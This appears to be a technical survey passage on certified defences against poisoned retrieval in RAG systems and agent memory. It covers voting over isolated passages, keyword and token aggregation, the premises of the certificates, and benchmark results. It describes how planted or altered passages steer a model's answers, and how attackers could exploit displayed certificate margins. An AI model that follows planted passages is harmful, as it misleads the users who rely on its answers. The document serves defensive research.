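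With even fewer samples, it makes more sense to state a probability than a radius. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) applies the same count to 20 entries from an agent's memory, with k = 5 and only five samples per query. The attacker needs at least three of the five samples to be contaminated to win. The probability of this is at most 10.4% with one planted entry and 40.2% with two, although the exact vote could be safe in both cases.

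### Random subsets or disjoint groups

Xiang and colleagues divide the list into disjoint groups of neighbouring passages, rather than sampling at random, and put each group to the model separately. Ten passages in pairs make five groups, so two planted passages can spoil at most two of the five votes, or 40%. If the model votes on all 45 possible pairs instead, two planted passages can spoil 17 votes, or 37.8%. This slightly lower share requires nine times as many calls, and the model reads nine times as much text because each passage appears in nine pairs.

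| List length (d) | Passages per call (k) | Random subsets: largest radius | Random subsets: calls for an exact vote | Disjoint groups: largest radius | Disjoint groups: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 45 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 15,504 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 14 | 1,225 | 12 | 25 |
| 50 | 5 | 6 | 2,118,760 | 4 | 10 |

As with subsets of training data, random subsets do better because two planted passages sometimes fall into the same subset. On a list of ten, this doesn't change the largest radius for any group size. On longer lists, it increases the radius by a few passages but takes far more computation.

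Random subsets also help when the vote is not unanimous. To withstand two altered passages, a system with five groups needs all five to agree, and one irrelevant pair of web pages can prevent that. A system with 45 pairs can withstand two altered passages even if five pairs disagree. This tolerance probably matters more in practice than the difference between 37.8% and 40%, because search results often include pages that don't answer the question.

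Group size involves the same trade-off in both designs. Xiang and colleagues found that larger groups generally gave more accurate answers without an attack, but lower certified accuracy. Putting all ten passages in one group gives an ordinary RAG system, which a single planted passage can control.

### When the answer needs two passages together

Setting k = 1 gives the largest radius with the least computation, but a model that sees one passage at a time can't combine facts from different pages. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) gives the example of a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. Answering it requires knowing that *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, that his band formed in Toronto, and that the buses there leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. If these facts are on three different pages, a model that reads each page separately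 misses the answer, even when all three pages are on the list and none is poisoned.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Transformer-Based Question Answering Models and RAG-Enhanced Design* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which the system has to find two relevant passages among ten, as a standard difficulty. A random sample of k passages contains both with probability k(k−1)/90, which is 1 in 45 for k = 2, 13% for k = 4 and 47% for k = 7. Most samples contain both passages only if k is at least 8, but a certificate for even one planted passage requires k ≤ 4. Disjoint pairs are no better, because they put the two passages together only if the passages happen to be neighbours.

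No choice of k resolves this conflict. An honest passage that is the only source of a necessary fact appears in k/d of the samples, as often as a single planted passage, so any vote that overrides the planted passage will also override the honest one. Letting the model answer "I don't know" when information is missing, and excluding those answers from the vote, doesn't help either. The two passages would then carry equal weight, and the attacker could at least force a tie. The bound suits questions that several pages answer independently.

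It is less clear how much isolation reduces accuracy on real multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. Tan and colleagues ran Xiang and colleagues' method on HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, with lists of eight passages and no attack. With the language model Mistral-7B, it answered 57% correctly, compared with 55% for ordinary RAG. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy fell from 55% to 44%, but it fell further, from 67% to 48%, on Natural Questions, whose questions mostly need a single fact. Combining facts therefore can't be the main reason for Vicuna's losses. Mistral's result suggests that many HotpotQA questions don't need both passages, or that the model already knew part of the answer.

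Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and applying the defence to each. If a certificate guarantees that the attacker can't change the answer to one sub-question, the next search will use the same query as it would without the attack. But each search returns a new list, so the limit of ρ planted passages has to hold for every list. The system also has to split the question without using text that the attacker could have written.

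### Injected and altered passages

An attacker can change a retrieved list in two ways. Injection adds new texts to the collection. If the retriever always returns ten passages and one planted text makes the list, the genuine passage in tenth place drops out. Alteration changes passages already on the list, such as by editing a Wikipedia article, and can remove the best source instead of the worst.

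Injecting a passage seems to break the pixel proof, which compares two inputs position by position. Suppose the clean list is P1 to P10 and a planted passage X takes first place, so the list becomes X, P1, P2 and so on up to P9. Every position now holds a different passage, and the L0 distance is 10 even though the attacker added only one. Inserting a word caused the same problem for masked sentences.

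This problem is easier to solve here, because the proof can match samples by the passages they contain and ignore their positions. Nine passages, P1 to P9, are on both lists. With k = 2 they form 36 pairs, and each list has 45 equally likely pairs in total. The remaining nine pairs contain P10 before the attack and X after it. In general, the two lists have d−ρ passages in common, and therefore C(d−ρ, k) samples in common. If the model gives the same answers to these samples, the votes can differ only on the rest, which make up a fraction Δ of each list's samples. This is the original bound, and it also covers alteration, even if an edited passage moves up or down the ranking.

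Matching by content requires the prompt to depend only on the passages in the sample and their relative order. Injection doesn't change the relative order of the honest passages, so P2 still comes before P5. But if the prompt labels each passage with its search rank, "result 2" and "result 5" become "result 3" and "result 6". The model then receives a different prompt and may answer differently. In this example, the two lists would have no prompts in common, and the guarantee would disappear. Renumbering the passages within each sample avoids the problem. If the retriever might reorder honest passages in response to a planted one, the system can sort each sample by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

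Disjoint groups of neighbours are more sensitive to shifted positions. Xiang and colleagues work through a list of six passages in three pairs: P1 with P2, P3 with P4, and P5 with P6. If a planted passage X takes first place, the pairs become X with P1, P2 with P3, and P4 with P5. Only one pair contains the planted text, but none of the original pairs remains, so the new votes can't be inferred from the original ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify every set of honest groups that could remain, which means trying each position for the planted passages and, for alteration, each choice of passages to remove. Sampling all pairs makes this unnecessary, because P2 with P3 is already among them.

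Alteration is the stronger attack because it lets the attacker remove any passage, not just the last. Suppose the system gives the model ten passages one at a time. Five support A, three support B, and two, including the last, support neither. If the attacker injects one passage for B, the last passage drops out and A still wins by 5 to 4. If the attacker instead rewrites one of the passages supporting A to support B, the vote is tied at 4 to 4.

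Xiang and colleagues measured the difference using Mistral-7B, ten passages and one corrupted passage. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was 71% against injection and 59% against alteration. On two sets of questions with short free-form answers, which they combined by keywords, it was 38% against injection and 28% against alteration for one set, and 26% and 20% for the other. Each set had only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is not, because an altered list can match any list that injection could produce.

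The higher figures for injection require knowing the honest list. Xiang and colleagues know it because they certify on test data, where they also know the correct answers. The operator of a deployed system sees only the list that arrives. Any passage on it might be the planted one, and the operator can't see the passage it displaced. To prove that the answer matches the one the honest list would have given, the operator has to use the stricter rule for alteration.

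If the collection holds fewer than d entries, injection lengthens the list without pushing anything out. Sharma's small memory store has ten entries, and one planted entry makes it eleven. With k = 5, the attacked list has 462 samples, of which 252 (54.5%) are clean. If all the clean samples give the honest answer, it still wins, whereas on a list fixed at ten it would only tie. However, the lists before and after the attack have different numbers of samples, so Δ no longer compares them on the same basis. The honest answer keeps at least 54.5% of its original share.

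### The premises of the theorem

For a list of fixed length, the planted passages can't change the most common answer, whatever they contain, if the theorem's five premises hold.

1. **At most ρ planted passages are on the list.** The limit applies to what the retriever returns, not to the whole collection. An attacker may publish a thousand pages without violating it if only one gets through. The honest and the attacked list must also have at least d−ρ passages in common.

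2. **The attacker can't predict or influence the samples.** Every set of k passages must be equally likely, whatever the ranks of its members, and the draws must not depend on the attack. The premise is unnecessary if the system runs every subset. Shen and colleagues deliberately break with equal probabilities and prefer highly ranked documents, which an attacker should find harder to corrupt. With their weights for a list of 50 and two draws per sample, a planted document in first place appears in about 19% of samples and one in last place in about 0.1%, while uniform pairs would give 4% for both. Such a scheme needs its own formula for Δ.

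3. **A planted passage has no effect on samples that don't contain it.** The model must answer each sample in a separate call, without memory of the others, from a prompt that meets the condition on order and labels. Steps that process the whole list beforehand can violate this premise. For example, a filter that removes near-duplicates might delete an honest passage because it resembles a planted one, and a summary of all ten passages would carry the attacker's text into every sample.

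4. **The system counts votes faithfully.** Answers with the same meaning must count as the same answer. In the earlier example, 28 clean pairs outvote 17 contaminated ones. But if the honest answers split into 10 for "Mount Everest", 9 for "Everest" and 9 for "It is Everest", a count of exact wording makes "Mount Fuji" the winner with 17. Sharma points out that an attacker benefits from this naturally, since a planted claim tends to come back in the same words while honest answers vary. Whatever decides which answers match must not take instructions from the answers themselves.

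5. **The honest answer has a sufficient majority among the clean samples.** Its lead over every rival in those samples must exceed the number of contaminated samples, because all of these may vote for the rival. For pairs from a list of ten with two planted passages, the lead has to be at least 18 of the 28 clean votes. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever a clean pair includes a useful passage, and otherwise abstains. Three useful passages among the eight honest ones then produce exactly 18 correct votes, and two produce only 13. This agrees with the limit that Xiang and colleagues state for any defence that relies on the passages alone: useful passages have to outnumber malicious ones, or even a human reader could not tell which answer to believe.

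## Answering from isolated passages and combining the texts

Counting votes is easy when a question comes with its possible answers. The language model reads one passage at a time and picks A, B, C or D, and the system counts the letters. An open question has no such list, so correct answers worded differently can split the vote, as *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) notes. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes majority voting as limited to tasks where answers match exactly, such as arithmetic and multiple choice.

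RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024 and have since revised, doesn't need exact matches. By default, it gives the model each passage separately and combines the outputs by one of two rules. Keyword aggregation counts words in the finished answers. Decoding aggregation writes a single answer, choosing each token by combining the model's predictions from all the passages.

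For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote, and the model can also choose a fifth option, "No information found". An attacker who injects ρ passages can add at most ρ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer wins if its lead among the d−ρ remaining unpoisoned passages is larger than ρ.

### Counting keywords instead of answers

In keyword aggregation, the model answers the question once for each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant. The system ignores the "I don't know" replies and extracts keywords from the other answers. These keywords are nouns, names, numbers, adjectives, adverbs and symbols in their dictionary form, and phrases made of several such words in a row. "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" both contain the keyword "Everest", so these two answers support each other.

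The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count, so ρ planted passages can add at most ρ to any keyword. A keyword survives if its count reaches the threshold

μ = min(α · n, β),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the operator chooses α and β. The cap β matters when many passages produce an answer. When only a few do, the lower value α · n keeps the system from discarding every keyword. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3, which gives a threshold of 2 if all ten passages produce an answer.

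Finally, the system sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically and asks the same model to answer the question with these words as suggestions. This prompt contains neither the passages nor the counts, so the attacker's text can reach it only as separate keywords. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) uses a similar rule where there is no attacker. It votes on free-form answers to HotpotQA by counting how many responses contain each shared stretch of text.

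Keywords lose the relations between words. If every passage says that Spain beat England, the last prompt contains the keywords "England" and "Spain", and the model has to rely on its training or guess to identify the winner. This matters less when the answer is a single name or number than when it is a biography. For biographies, the model lists short phrases for each passage instead of writing full text, and the system keeps only phrases of more than two words. Xiang and colleagues switched to short phrases mainly because full texts produced too many keywords to certify.

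### Which keywords the attacker controls

A certificate has to cover every answer the system could give after an attack. The planted passage can contain any text, but it can change the last prompt only by affecting which keywords survive. Suppose the attacker injects one passage, the nine remaining honest passages all produce an answer, and the threshold is 2.

| Keyword | Count in the nine honest answers | Count after the attack | Does it survive? |
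|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 8 | 8 or 9 | always |
| Nepal | 2 | 2 or 3 | always |
| Himalayas | 1 | 1 or 2 | if the attacker wishes |
| K2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | if the attacker wishes |
| Fuji | 0 | 0 or 1 | never |

A keyword always survives if its count among the honest answers is at least μ, and never survives if that count is below μ − ρ. If the count is in between, the attacker decides whether the keyword survives.

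This example has two such keywords, so four different sets can reach the last prompt: "Everest" and "Nepal" alone, with "Himalayas", with "K2", or with both. The certification procedure runs the model on all four and compares each reply with the reference answer. The question has a certificate against one planted passage if every reply contains "Everest", but not if the model replies "K2" to either prompt that includes it. The attacker can't get "Fuji" into the prompt, but can promote a wrong answer that an honest page mentioned.

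The planted passage may also lead the model to reply "I don't know". That reduces n and can lower the threshold, so the procedure repeats the enumeration for each possible number of planted answers.

Each undecided keyword doubles the number of sets, so fifteen give 32,768 prompts. With more than fifteen, Xiang and colleagues stop and count the question as uncertified. Some certificates are therefore missing because of limited computation rather than a weakness in the system.

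The procedure works only if the threshold is larger than ρ. Otherwise the attacker can get any word into the last prompt, so the possible prompts can't be listed. With α = 0.2 and one planted passage, at least five honest passages have to produce an answer. With two planted passages in a list of ten, the same setting can't certify anything, because two copies of any word reach the threshold of 2. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds give better protection against several planted passages but slightly lower accuracy without an attack, because they also remove honest keywords.

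If the attacker alters passages instead of injecting them, the procedure starts from the counts in all ten honest answers. The attacker can lower a count as well as raise it, so a keyword is certain to survive only if its count is at least μ + ρ.

### Voting on one token at a time

Decoding aggregation combines next-token probabilities instead of keywords. The system first drops every passage for which the model would reply "I don't know" with a probability of 99% or more. The model then reads each remaining passage separately, along with the question and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. One passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so ρ planted passages can add at most ρ.

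If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system adds the leading token to the answer. Otherwise it adds the token that the model predicts without any passages, which planted text does not influence. The model may have little information about the subject, but many tokens in a long text can be predicted from the rest of the sentence, so the fallback often does no harm.

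Different wordings compete less here than in a vote on complete answers. "Mount Everest" and "Everest" compete for the first token. But once "Mount" is chosen, the model continues from the same partial answer for every passage, and the passages that had supported "Everest" as the first token can support "Everest" as the next one.

Suppose that, for the first token, the nine honest passages give "Mount" a total of 6.1 and "Everest" 2.2. The lead is 3.9, and one planted passage can raise or lower it by at most 1. With η = 0 or η = 1, the system chooses "Mount" whatever the attacker does. With η = 4, the attacker can choose between "Mount" and the fallback token by moving the lead above or below 4.

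Let L be the leading token's lead among the honest passages. The leading token is certain if L > η + ρ, and the fallback is certain if L ≤ η − ρ. If L lies between |η − ρ| and η + ρ, the attacker may be able to choose between those two tokens but can't introduce a third. In the remaining case, which occurs only when η is smaller than ρ, the attacker may be able to insert a token of their own. With one planted passage, the cases are as follows.

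| Threshold | Top token certain | Top token or fallback | Fallback certain | Attacker may insert a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | L > 1 | never | never | L ≤ 1 |
| η = 1 | L > 2 | L ≤ 2 | never | never |
| η = 4 | L > 5 | 3 < L ≤ 5 | L ≤ 3 | never |

Whenever the attacker can choose between two tokens, the certification procedure follows both. The possible answers form a tree, and each path from the first token to the last is one complete answer. The certified score is the score of the worst answer in the tree. If at any point the attacker could insert a token of their own, the procedure stops and the score is zero.

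Xiang and colleagues used η = 0 for short answers, so the tree has no branches and a certificate requires every token to lead by more than 1. For biographies, they tried η = 1, which gives better text, and η = 4, which gives more protection. With η = 1, every lead of 2 or less creates a branch, and ten branches can produce 1,024 biographies. When a tree became too large, they scored a random 100 of its answers and reported the lowest score. These scores are estimates, not certificates, because an answer they didn't score might be worse.

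### Results with one planted passage in ten

The experiments used the language models Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5-turbo, with the top ten Google Search results for each question. Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, a benchmark about current events with multiple-choice and open versions. An open answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by certified accuracy against one injected passage.

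| Model and rule | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, open | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, vote | 81% / 71% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B, keywords | – | 71% / 38% | 61% / 26% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | – | 62% / 37% | 62% / 29% |
| Llama-2-7B, vote | 78% / 69% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | – | 64% / 34% | 56% / 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, decoding | – | 61% / 31% | 53% / 36% |
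| GPT-3.5, vote | 76.4% / 69.6% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | – | 56.4% / 37.8% | 54.2% / 37.0% |

As a share of ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy was about 90% on multiple-choice questions and between 43% and 68% on open questions. An attacker has more ways to disturb free text, and each undecided keyword or narrow lead can prevent certification. Samples of 100 questions leave an uncertainty of about nine percentage points either way, so the table doesn't show which of the two rules is better.

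Isolation usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama-2 in an ordinary RAG system scored 79%, 61% and 57% on the three sets, so keyword aggregation scored three points higher on one open set and one point lower on the other. The two largest losses, both on open RealtimeQA questions, were seven points for Mistral with decoding aggregation and nine for GPT-3.5 with keyword aggregation. When Xiang and colleagues ran actual attacks with one planted passage, RobustRAG's accuracy stayed well above its certified level.

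The best baseline for certified accuracy is a model that ignores the passages, since no planted passage can affect its answers. Without retrieval, Llama-2 correctly answered 2% of the open RealtimeQA questions and 10% of Natural Questions, far below its certified accuracy with RobustRAG. Mistral correctly answered 8% and 30%, so its certified accuracy of 26–29% on Natural Questions was no better than its accuracy without retrieval. When there was no attack, however, RobustRAG answered about twice as many of those questions correctly as Mistral did without retrieval.

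The biographies show the same problem more clearly. GPT-3.5 rated the texts for 50 people from 0 to 100, using a reference that GPT-4 had written from each person's Wikipedia article. Mistral scored 78.4 with ordinary RAG and 59.4 without retrieval. Keyword aggregation scored 64.8 with a certified score of 46.6, and decoding aggregation with η = 4 scored 63.4 with a certified score of 51.2. Both certified scores are below Mistral's score without retrieval. Llama-2 scored only 19.6 without retrieval, so its certified score of 46.4 with keyword aggregation was a gain. In all these cases, the proof covers the set of texts that the system could produce, but another language model still judges their quality.

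With groups of three passages, Mistral with decoding aggregation recovered the seven points it had lost on RealtimeQA, but certified accuracy fell because ten passages form only four such groups. Both measures improved when Xiang and colleagues increased the list length d from 2 to 20, although the gains were smaller beyond ten passages, where search results tend to add little new information. Mistral's certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was still above 50% with three planted passages in ten, but fell to zero with five.

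Decoding aggregation was more vulnerable to altered passages than keyword aggregation. When the attacker could rewrite any one passage instead of injecting one, Mistral's certified accuracy with decoding fell from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions. With keywords, it fell by ten and six points, respectively.

Ten separate calls took much less than ten times as long as one, since each call reads only one passage. On one graphics card, Mistral took 0.62 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question, compared with 0.38 for ordinary RAG. An open RealtimeQA answer took 1.22 seconds with keywords, 0.51 with decoding and 0.44 with ordinary RAG. These prompts contained one worked example. With four examples, which must be repeated for every passage, the times rose to 1.68 and 1.32 seconds. A biography took 14.9 seconds with keywords, 9.6 with decoding and 7.7 with ordinary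 RAG. Decoding aggregation also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because the commercial interface would have required a separate call for each token.

All three models date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies have rerun RobustRAG on newer models, but they report accuracy under particular attacks, and certified accuracy for newer models seems to be missing. *ShieldRAG* (2026) tested it with Llama-3.1-8B and found accuracies of 43%, 56% and 76% in three tests without planted documents, with accuracy falling as the number of planted documents rose. *TrustRAG* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues also compared it with other defences, and Shen and colleagues ran it on lists of 50 passages. A model that reads each passage more reliably should produce larger leads and so more certificates, but planted passages would still have to be in the minority.

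### Certificates for a test set and certificates for a live query

Xiang and colleagues' procedure needs the unpoisoned passages and a reference answer, so it can only evaluate a system in advance, on a test set. Someone who asks a new question can't use it to check whether the answer they get is one of the safe ones.

The operator can use a vote margin to answer a more limited version of that question. When each passage casts one vote, the operator can apply the vote-gap rule, n_A − n_B > 2ρ, to the list as it arrived, and abstain if the lead is too small. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe this as the standard way to use a certificate, in which the operator applies it to an input that an attacker may already have altered and relies on the prediction only if the input passes.

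The proof then has to work backwards from the received list. The attacker turned an honest list into the received one, so the operator must cover every honest list it could have come from. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set of possible honest lists the inverse ball. If the attacker replaces units, the two directions are alike, because undoing a replacement is also a replacement, but if the attacker inserts units, the operator has to consider deletions.

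The difference can decide whether a question has a certificate. In the earlier list of ten passages, with five for A and three for B, the test-set procedure certifies A against one injected passage. An operator who receives the same list, with no attack, must abstain because A leads by exactly 2 and the operator needs a lead of more than 2.

For a multiple-choice vote, the condition for certifying an answer against altered passages is the same on a test set as in a live system. So Mistral's certified accuracy of 59% against one altered passage is also the share of test questions that a live system would have answered correctly and could have certified if it were not under attack. The 71% figure overstates this share.

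The live check on a vote needs no further calls to the model, because the system has already collected the votes. The check takes more computation for image classifiers with Gaussian noise. In one ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, certifying each image took 2,000 runs of the network. They reduced this to 51 with a substitute check calibrated on a sample of clean images. But the substitute limits only the average rate at which it approves changed predictions, so it gives no proof for any particular image.

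Decoding aggregation with η = 0 also allows a live check. If every token leads by more than 2ρ in the received totals, the honest list would have produced the same answer. The threshold is again the one for altered passages, so on Mistral's clean test lists, 23% of RealtimeQA questions and 13% of Natural Questions would have had a correct answer that passed this check.

Keywords are harder to check live. A keyword's count without poisoning differs from its received count by at most ρ, so the operator can be sure about the keyword only if its received count is at least μ + ρ or below μ − ρ. With a threshold of 2 and one planted passage, every keyword that appears in one or two answers is in doubt, and free-text answers nearly always contain some of these. The operator would have to run the last prompt with every combination of the doubtful keywords, allow for changes in the threshold, and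 decide without a reference answer whether all the replies mean the same thing.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a successfully attacked input can itself receive a certificate. Suppose the operator assumes ρ = 1, but the attacker controls seven of the ten passages. The vote is 7 to 3 for "Mount Fuji", and the lead of 4 is more than 2, so the check approves the answer. Nothing in the vote shows that the assumption about ρ is false.

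Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out places where an attack can't succeed and look elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. If a search assistant displayed the margin beside each answer, an attacker could pick the questions with the smallest margins and estimate how many pages to plant.

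## Random samples of search results and agent memory

RobustRAG gives each passage to the model exactly once, so its certificates involve no randomness. Three later systems work with subsets of the retrieved texts. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of documents that agree with one another, and draws random samples when the list is long. PRA-RAG compares numerical representations of subsets, and SMSR takes a vote over random samples of an agent's memory. All three come with theorems, but none guarantees that an attack leaves the answer unchanged.

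### Finding the largest set of documents that agree

In ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues use isolated answers only to decide which documents to trust. The language model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know". A second, smaller model then estimates whether each pair of answers is contradictory. The system keeps the largest set of documents in which no two answers were judged contradictory, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The language model then writes the final answer from all the documents in that set.

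Suppose two planted documents lead to "Mount Fuji" and the other eight lead to "Mount Everest". The graph has 16 lines, and those eight form the largest consistent set. The model reads all eight in full, so it keeps the details that keyword aggregation discards. With Mistral-7B and no attack, ReliabilityRAG's biographies scored 73.5 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for keyword aggregation.

The method selects exactly the honest documents if the contradiction detector never makes a mistake, honest documents never conflict, and fewer than half of the documents are planted. The honest documents then form one consistent set. Any consistent set that includes a planted document can't include an honest one, so it must be smaller.

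A second theorem allows for mistakes. Write h for the number of honest documents, ε₁ for the probability that the detector reports a conflict between two honest answers, and ε₂ for the probability that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. At most a fifth of the documents may be planted, and for some constant μ below one half the error rates must satisfy

ε₁ < μ/h and ε₂ < (1 − μ − 1/h)/e,

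where e ≈ 2.718. (The exact condition on ε₂ is slightly stricter.) The probability that a planted document enters the largest consistent set then falls exponentially as the list grows. With eight honest documents, two planted ones and μ = 1/4, the detector may raise a false alarm on at most 3.1% of honest pairs and miss at most 23% of the real conflicts.

For lists of this length, however, the theorem guarantees very little. The failure probability in the proof is the sum of two terms, one of which is exp(−μ(h−1)/6). With μ = 1/4, that term alone is 75% for eight honest documents and 54% for sixteen. The bound becomes useful only for much longer lists, but the search for the largest set checks every possible subset, which limits it to about 20 documents.

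The proof also assumes that the detector's mistakes on different pairs are independent, which seems unlikely. If eight honest pages all give the answer "Mount Everest" in similar words, a detector that misses the contradiction between a planted answer and one of those pages will probably miss it for all eight.

A simulation by Shen and colleagues gives better evidence for short lists. They generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. Planted documents almost never entered the largest set until a list of ten contained about three of them, or a list of 20 contained about seven. These error rates are outside the range the theorem covers, so the method may well be more robust than the proof shows, although the simulated errors were also independent.

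### Sampling documents by rank

For a list of 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each. A document's weight falls by 10% with each rank, so the first document has about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. The model answers from each sample, and the samples then replace single documents in the graph.

The guarantee for this version builds on the one for the graph. Let η be the total weight of the planted documents, so that a sample of k documents is clean with probability (1−η)^k. Suppose the graph method excludes all planted text with probability λ, provided that less than a share α of the T samples contain any. If (1−η)^k is greater than 1 − α, the complete system excludes all planted text with a probability of at least

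λ · (1 − exp(−2T · ((1−η)^k − (1−α))²)).

Shen and colleagues work through an example with η = 0.1, k = 2, T = 20 and α = 1/2. About 81% of samples are then clean, and if λ = 1, the formula gives 97.86%.

A single planted document at rank 1 has almost exactly this weight, so their own experiments can be used to test the example's assumptions. Using Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, they counted how often the planted document reached the final set. Under those assumptions, the figure would be about 2%. It was 61.4% at rank 1, 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50.

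A gap of this size means that the assumptions failed. Setting α to 1/2 and λ to 1 requires a perfect detector. For a detector that makes mistakes, the graph theorem covers only α = 1/5, and the formula then guarantees 0.4% instead of 97.86%. (An exact calculation gives 67%, still before multiplying by λ.) The system also discards samples that yield "I don't know", which removes honest samples and increases the planted document's share of the rest. Only 26% of the RealtimeQA documents contained the correct answer word for word, so the system probably discards many samples. A third possible cause is that a sample with one planted and one honest document still produces the honest answer, so it conflicts with nothing and carries the planted text into the final prompt.

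A planted document in the final prompt doesn't always change the answer, so accuracy fell less than these figures suggest. The table gives accuracy on 500 questions from Natural Questions with 50 documents, one of which contained an instruction to give a false answer.

| Model and method | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 25 | Planted at rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 60.8% | 40.4% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
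| Mistral-7B, keyword aggregation | 47.4% | 46.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B, weighted samples | 62.8% | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | 65.4% | 30.2% | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, keyword aggregation | 63.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, weighted samples | 68.6% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Weighted sampling was the most accurate method in every column, but it lost 8 to 11 points when the planted document came first, while keyword aggregation lost at most 3. Mistral in an ordinary RAG system did worst when the planted document came last, perhaps because the model attends most to the end of a prompt.

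Another experiment separates the effect of the weights from that of the graph. Shen and colleagues reversed the detector's verdicts at random with 50% probability, which made them no better than coin flips. With the planted document at rank 50, Mistral still answered 65% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 72% with the working detector and 9% in an ordinary RAG system. With the planted document at rank 1, accuracy fell from 54% to 42%, close to ordinary RAG's 41%. Low-ranked attacks therefore fail mostly because the system rarely samples the document. At rank 50, the chance that it appears in any of the 20 samples is 2.3%.

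The method thus depends on attackers being unable to reach the top of the list. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine companies have worked for more than two decades to make this difficult. But in their experiments they reordered the search results with a model that scores relevance to the question, and placed the planted document at each rank by hand. A PoisonedRAG text contains a copy of the question, so it should get a high relevance score. In a private document collection without a web search engine's other ranking signals, weighting by rank could help the attacker.

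### Limiting how far an embedding can move

PRA-RAG compares texts by their embeddings, the vectors that represent their meaning, instead of by the answers they lead to. By default, Tan and colleagues retrieve eight texts and form all 56 subsets of three. They join the three vectors in each subset into one, and measure the distance between two subsets as the angle between their joined vectors. Around each subset they draw the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the subsets, and they select the subset with the smallest ball. The system then averages the vectors of that subset's three texts, giving more weight to texts that resemble the question, and passes the average to the language model in place of the passages.

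The proof uses the fact that any two majorities overlap. Suppose that a ball of radius R around the original centre still contains more than half of the subsets after any attack within the budget. After such an attack, the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets has a radius of at most R. The two balls share at least one subset, and both centres are within R of it, so the centres are at most 2R apart. The system finds the smallest ball only approximately, so it reports a limit of 3R.

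An attacker who plants one of the eight texts can change 21 of the 56 subsets. The original ball must therefore contain 50 subsets so that at least 29 remain.

This limit doesn't apply to the answer, because passages that differ only in whether they name Everest or Fuji can have very similar embeddings. The certified limits are also large. On MS MARCO, a benchmark of questions from a search engine, the average limit under the PoisonedRAG attack was 1.37 radians (78°) for Mistral-7B and 1.91 radians (109°) for Vicuna-7B. Vectors of unrelated texts are often no more than about 90° apart, so a limit of 109° rules out very little. The proof also applies only to the joined vectors, not to the weighted average that the model receives.

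Tan and colleagues make conflicting statements about whether the method also needs clean and poisoned passages to be geometrically separate. When they describe the attacker, they write that they don't assume this, and that the certificate holds even if the passages' embeddings are very close. But in an appendix, they assume that most clean subsets lie inside some ball and that every subset with a planted text lies outside it by a clear margin. The claim that the selected subset is clean depends on this assumption, though the limit on movement does not. They concede in the appendix that without the assumption, no geometric method could guarantee a clean selection.

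An attacker can easily violate the assumption by copying an honest passage and changing one name. Subsets also overlap, which makes separation harder. If passage X is planted, the subset {P1, P2, X} shares two thirds of its vector with {P1, P2, P3}, while the clean subset {P4, P5, P6} shares none of its vector with {P1, P2, P3}.

Some of the experiments also exceed the budget. One set of tests retrieves 20 texts, four of which (20%) are planted. With subsets of three, only 560 of the 1,140 subsets are clean, less than half, and the share is smaller with subsets of four or five. The certificate would require a ball containing 1,151 subsets, but only 1,140 exist. Tan and colleagues report certified limits for these tests, but the theorem doesn't support them.

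In practice, the method resisted the tested attacks well. The next table gives results on MS MARCO under the PoisonedRAG attack, with what Tan and colleagues call 20% poisoning. This means one of the eight texts is planted, because 1.6 is rounded down.

| Method | Mistral-7B: accuracy without / with attack | Mistral-7B: attack success | Vicuna-7B: accuracy without / with attack | Vicuna-7B: attack success |
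|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 58% / 33% | 18% | 73% / 35% | 33% |
| Keyword aggregation | 61% / 66% | 12% | 59% / 40% | 7% |
| PRA-RAG, selected texts given as text | 59% / 59% | 4% | 65% / 71% | 2% |
| PRA-RAG, averaged vectors | 57% / 63% | 1% | 63% / 68% | 1% |

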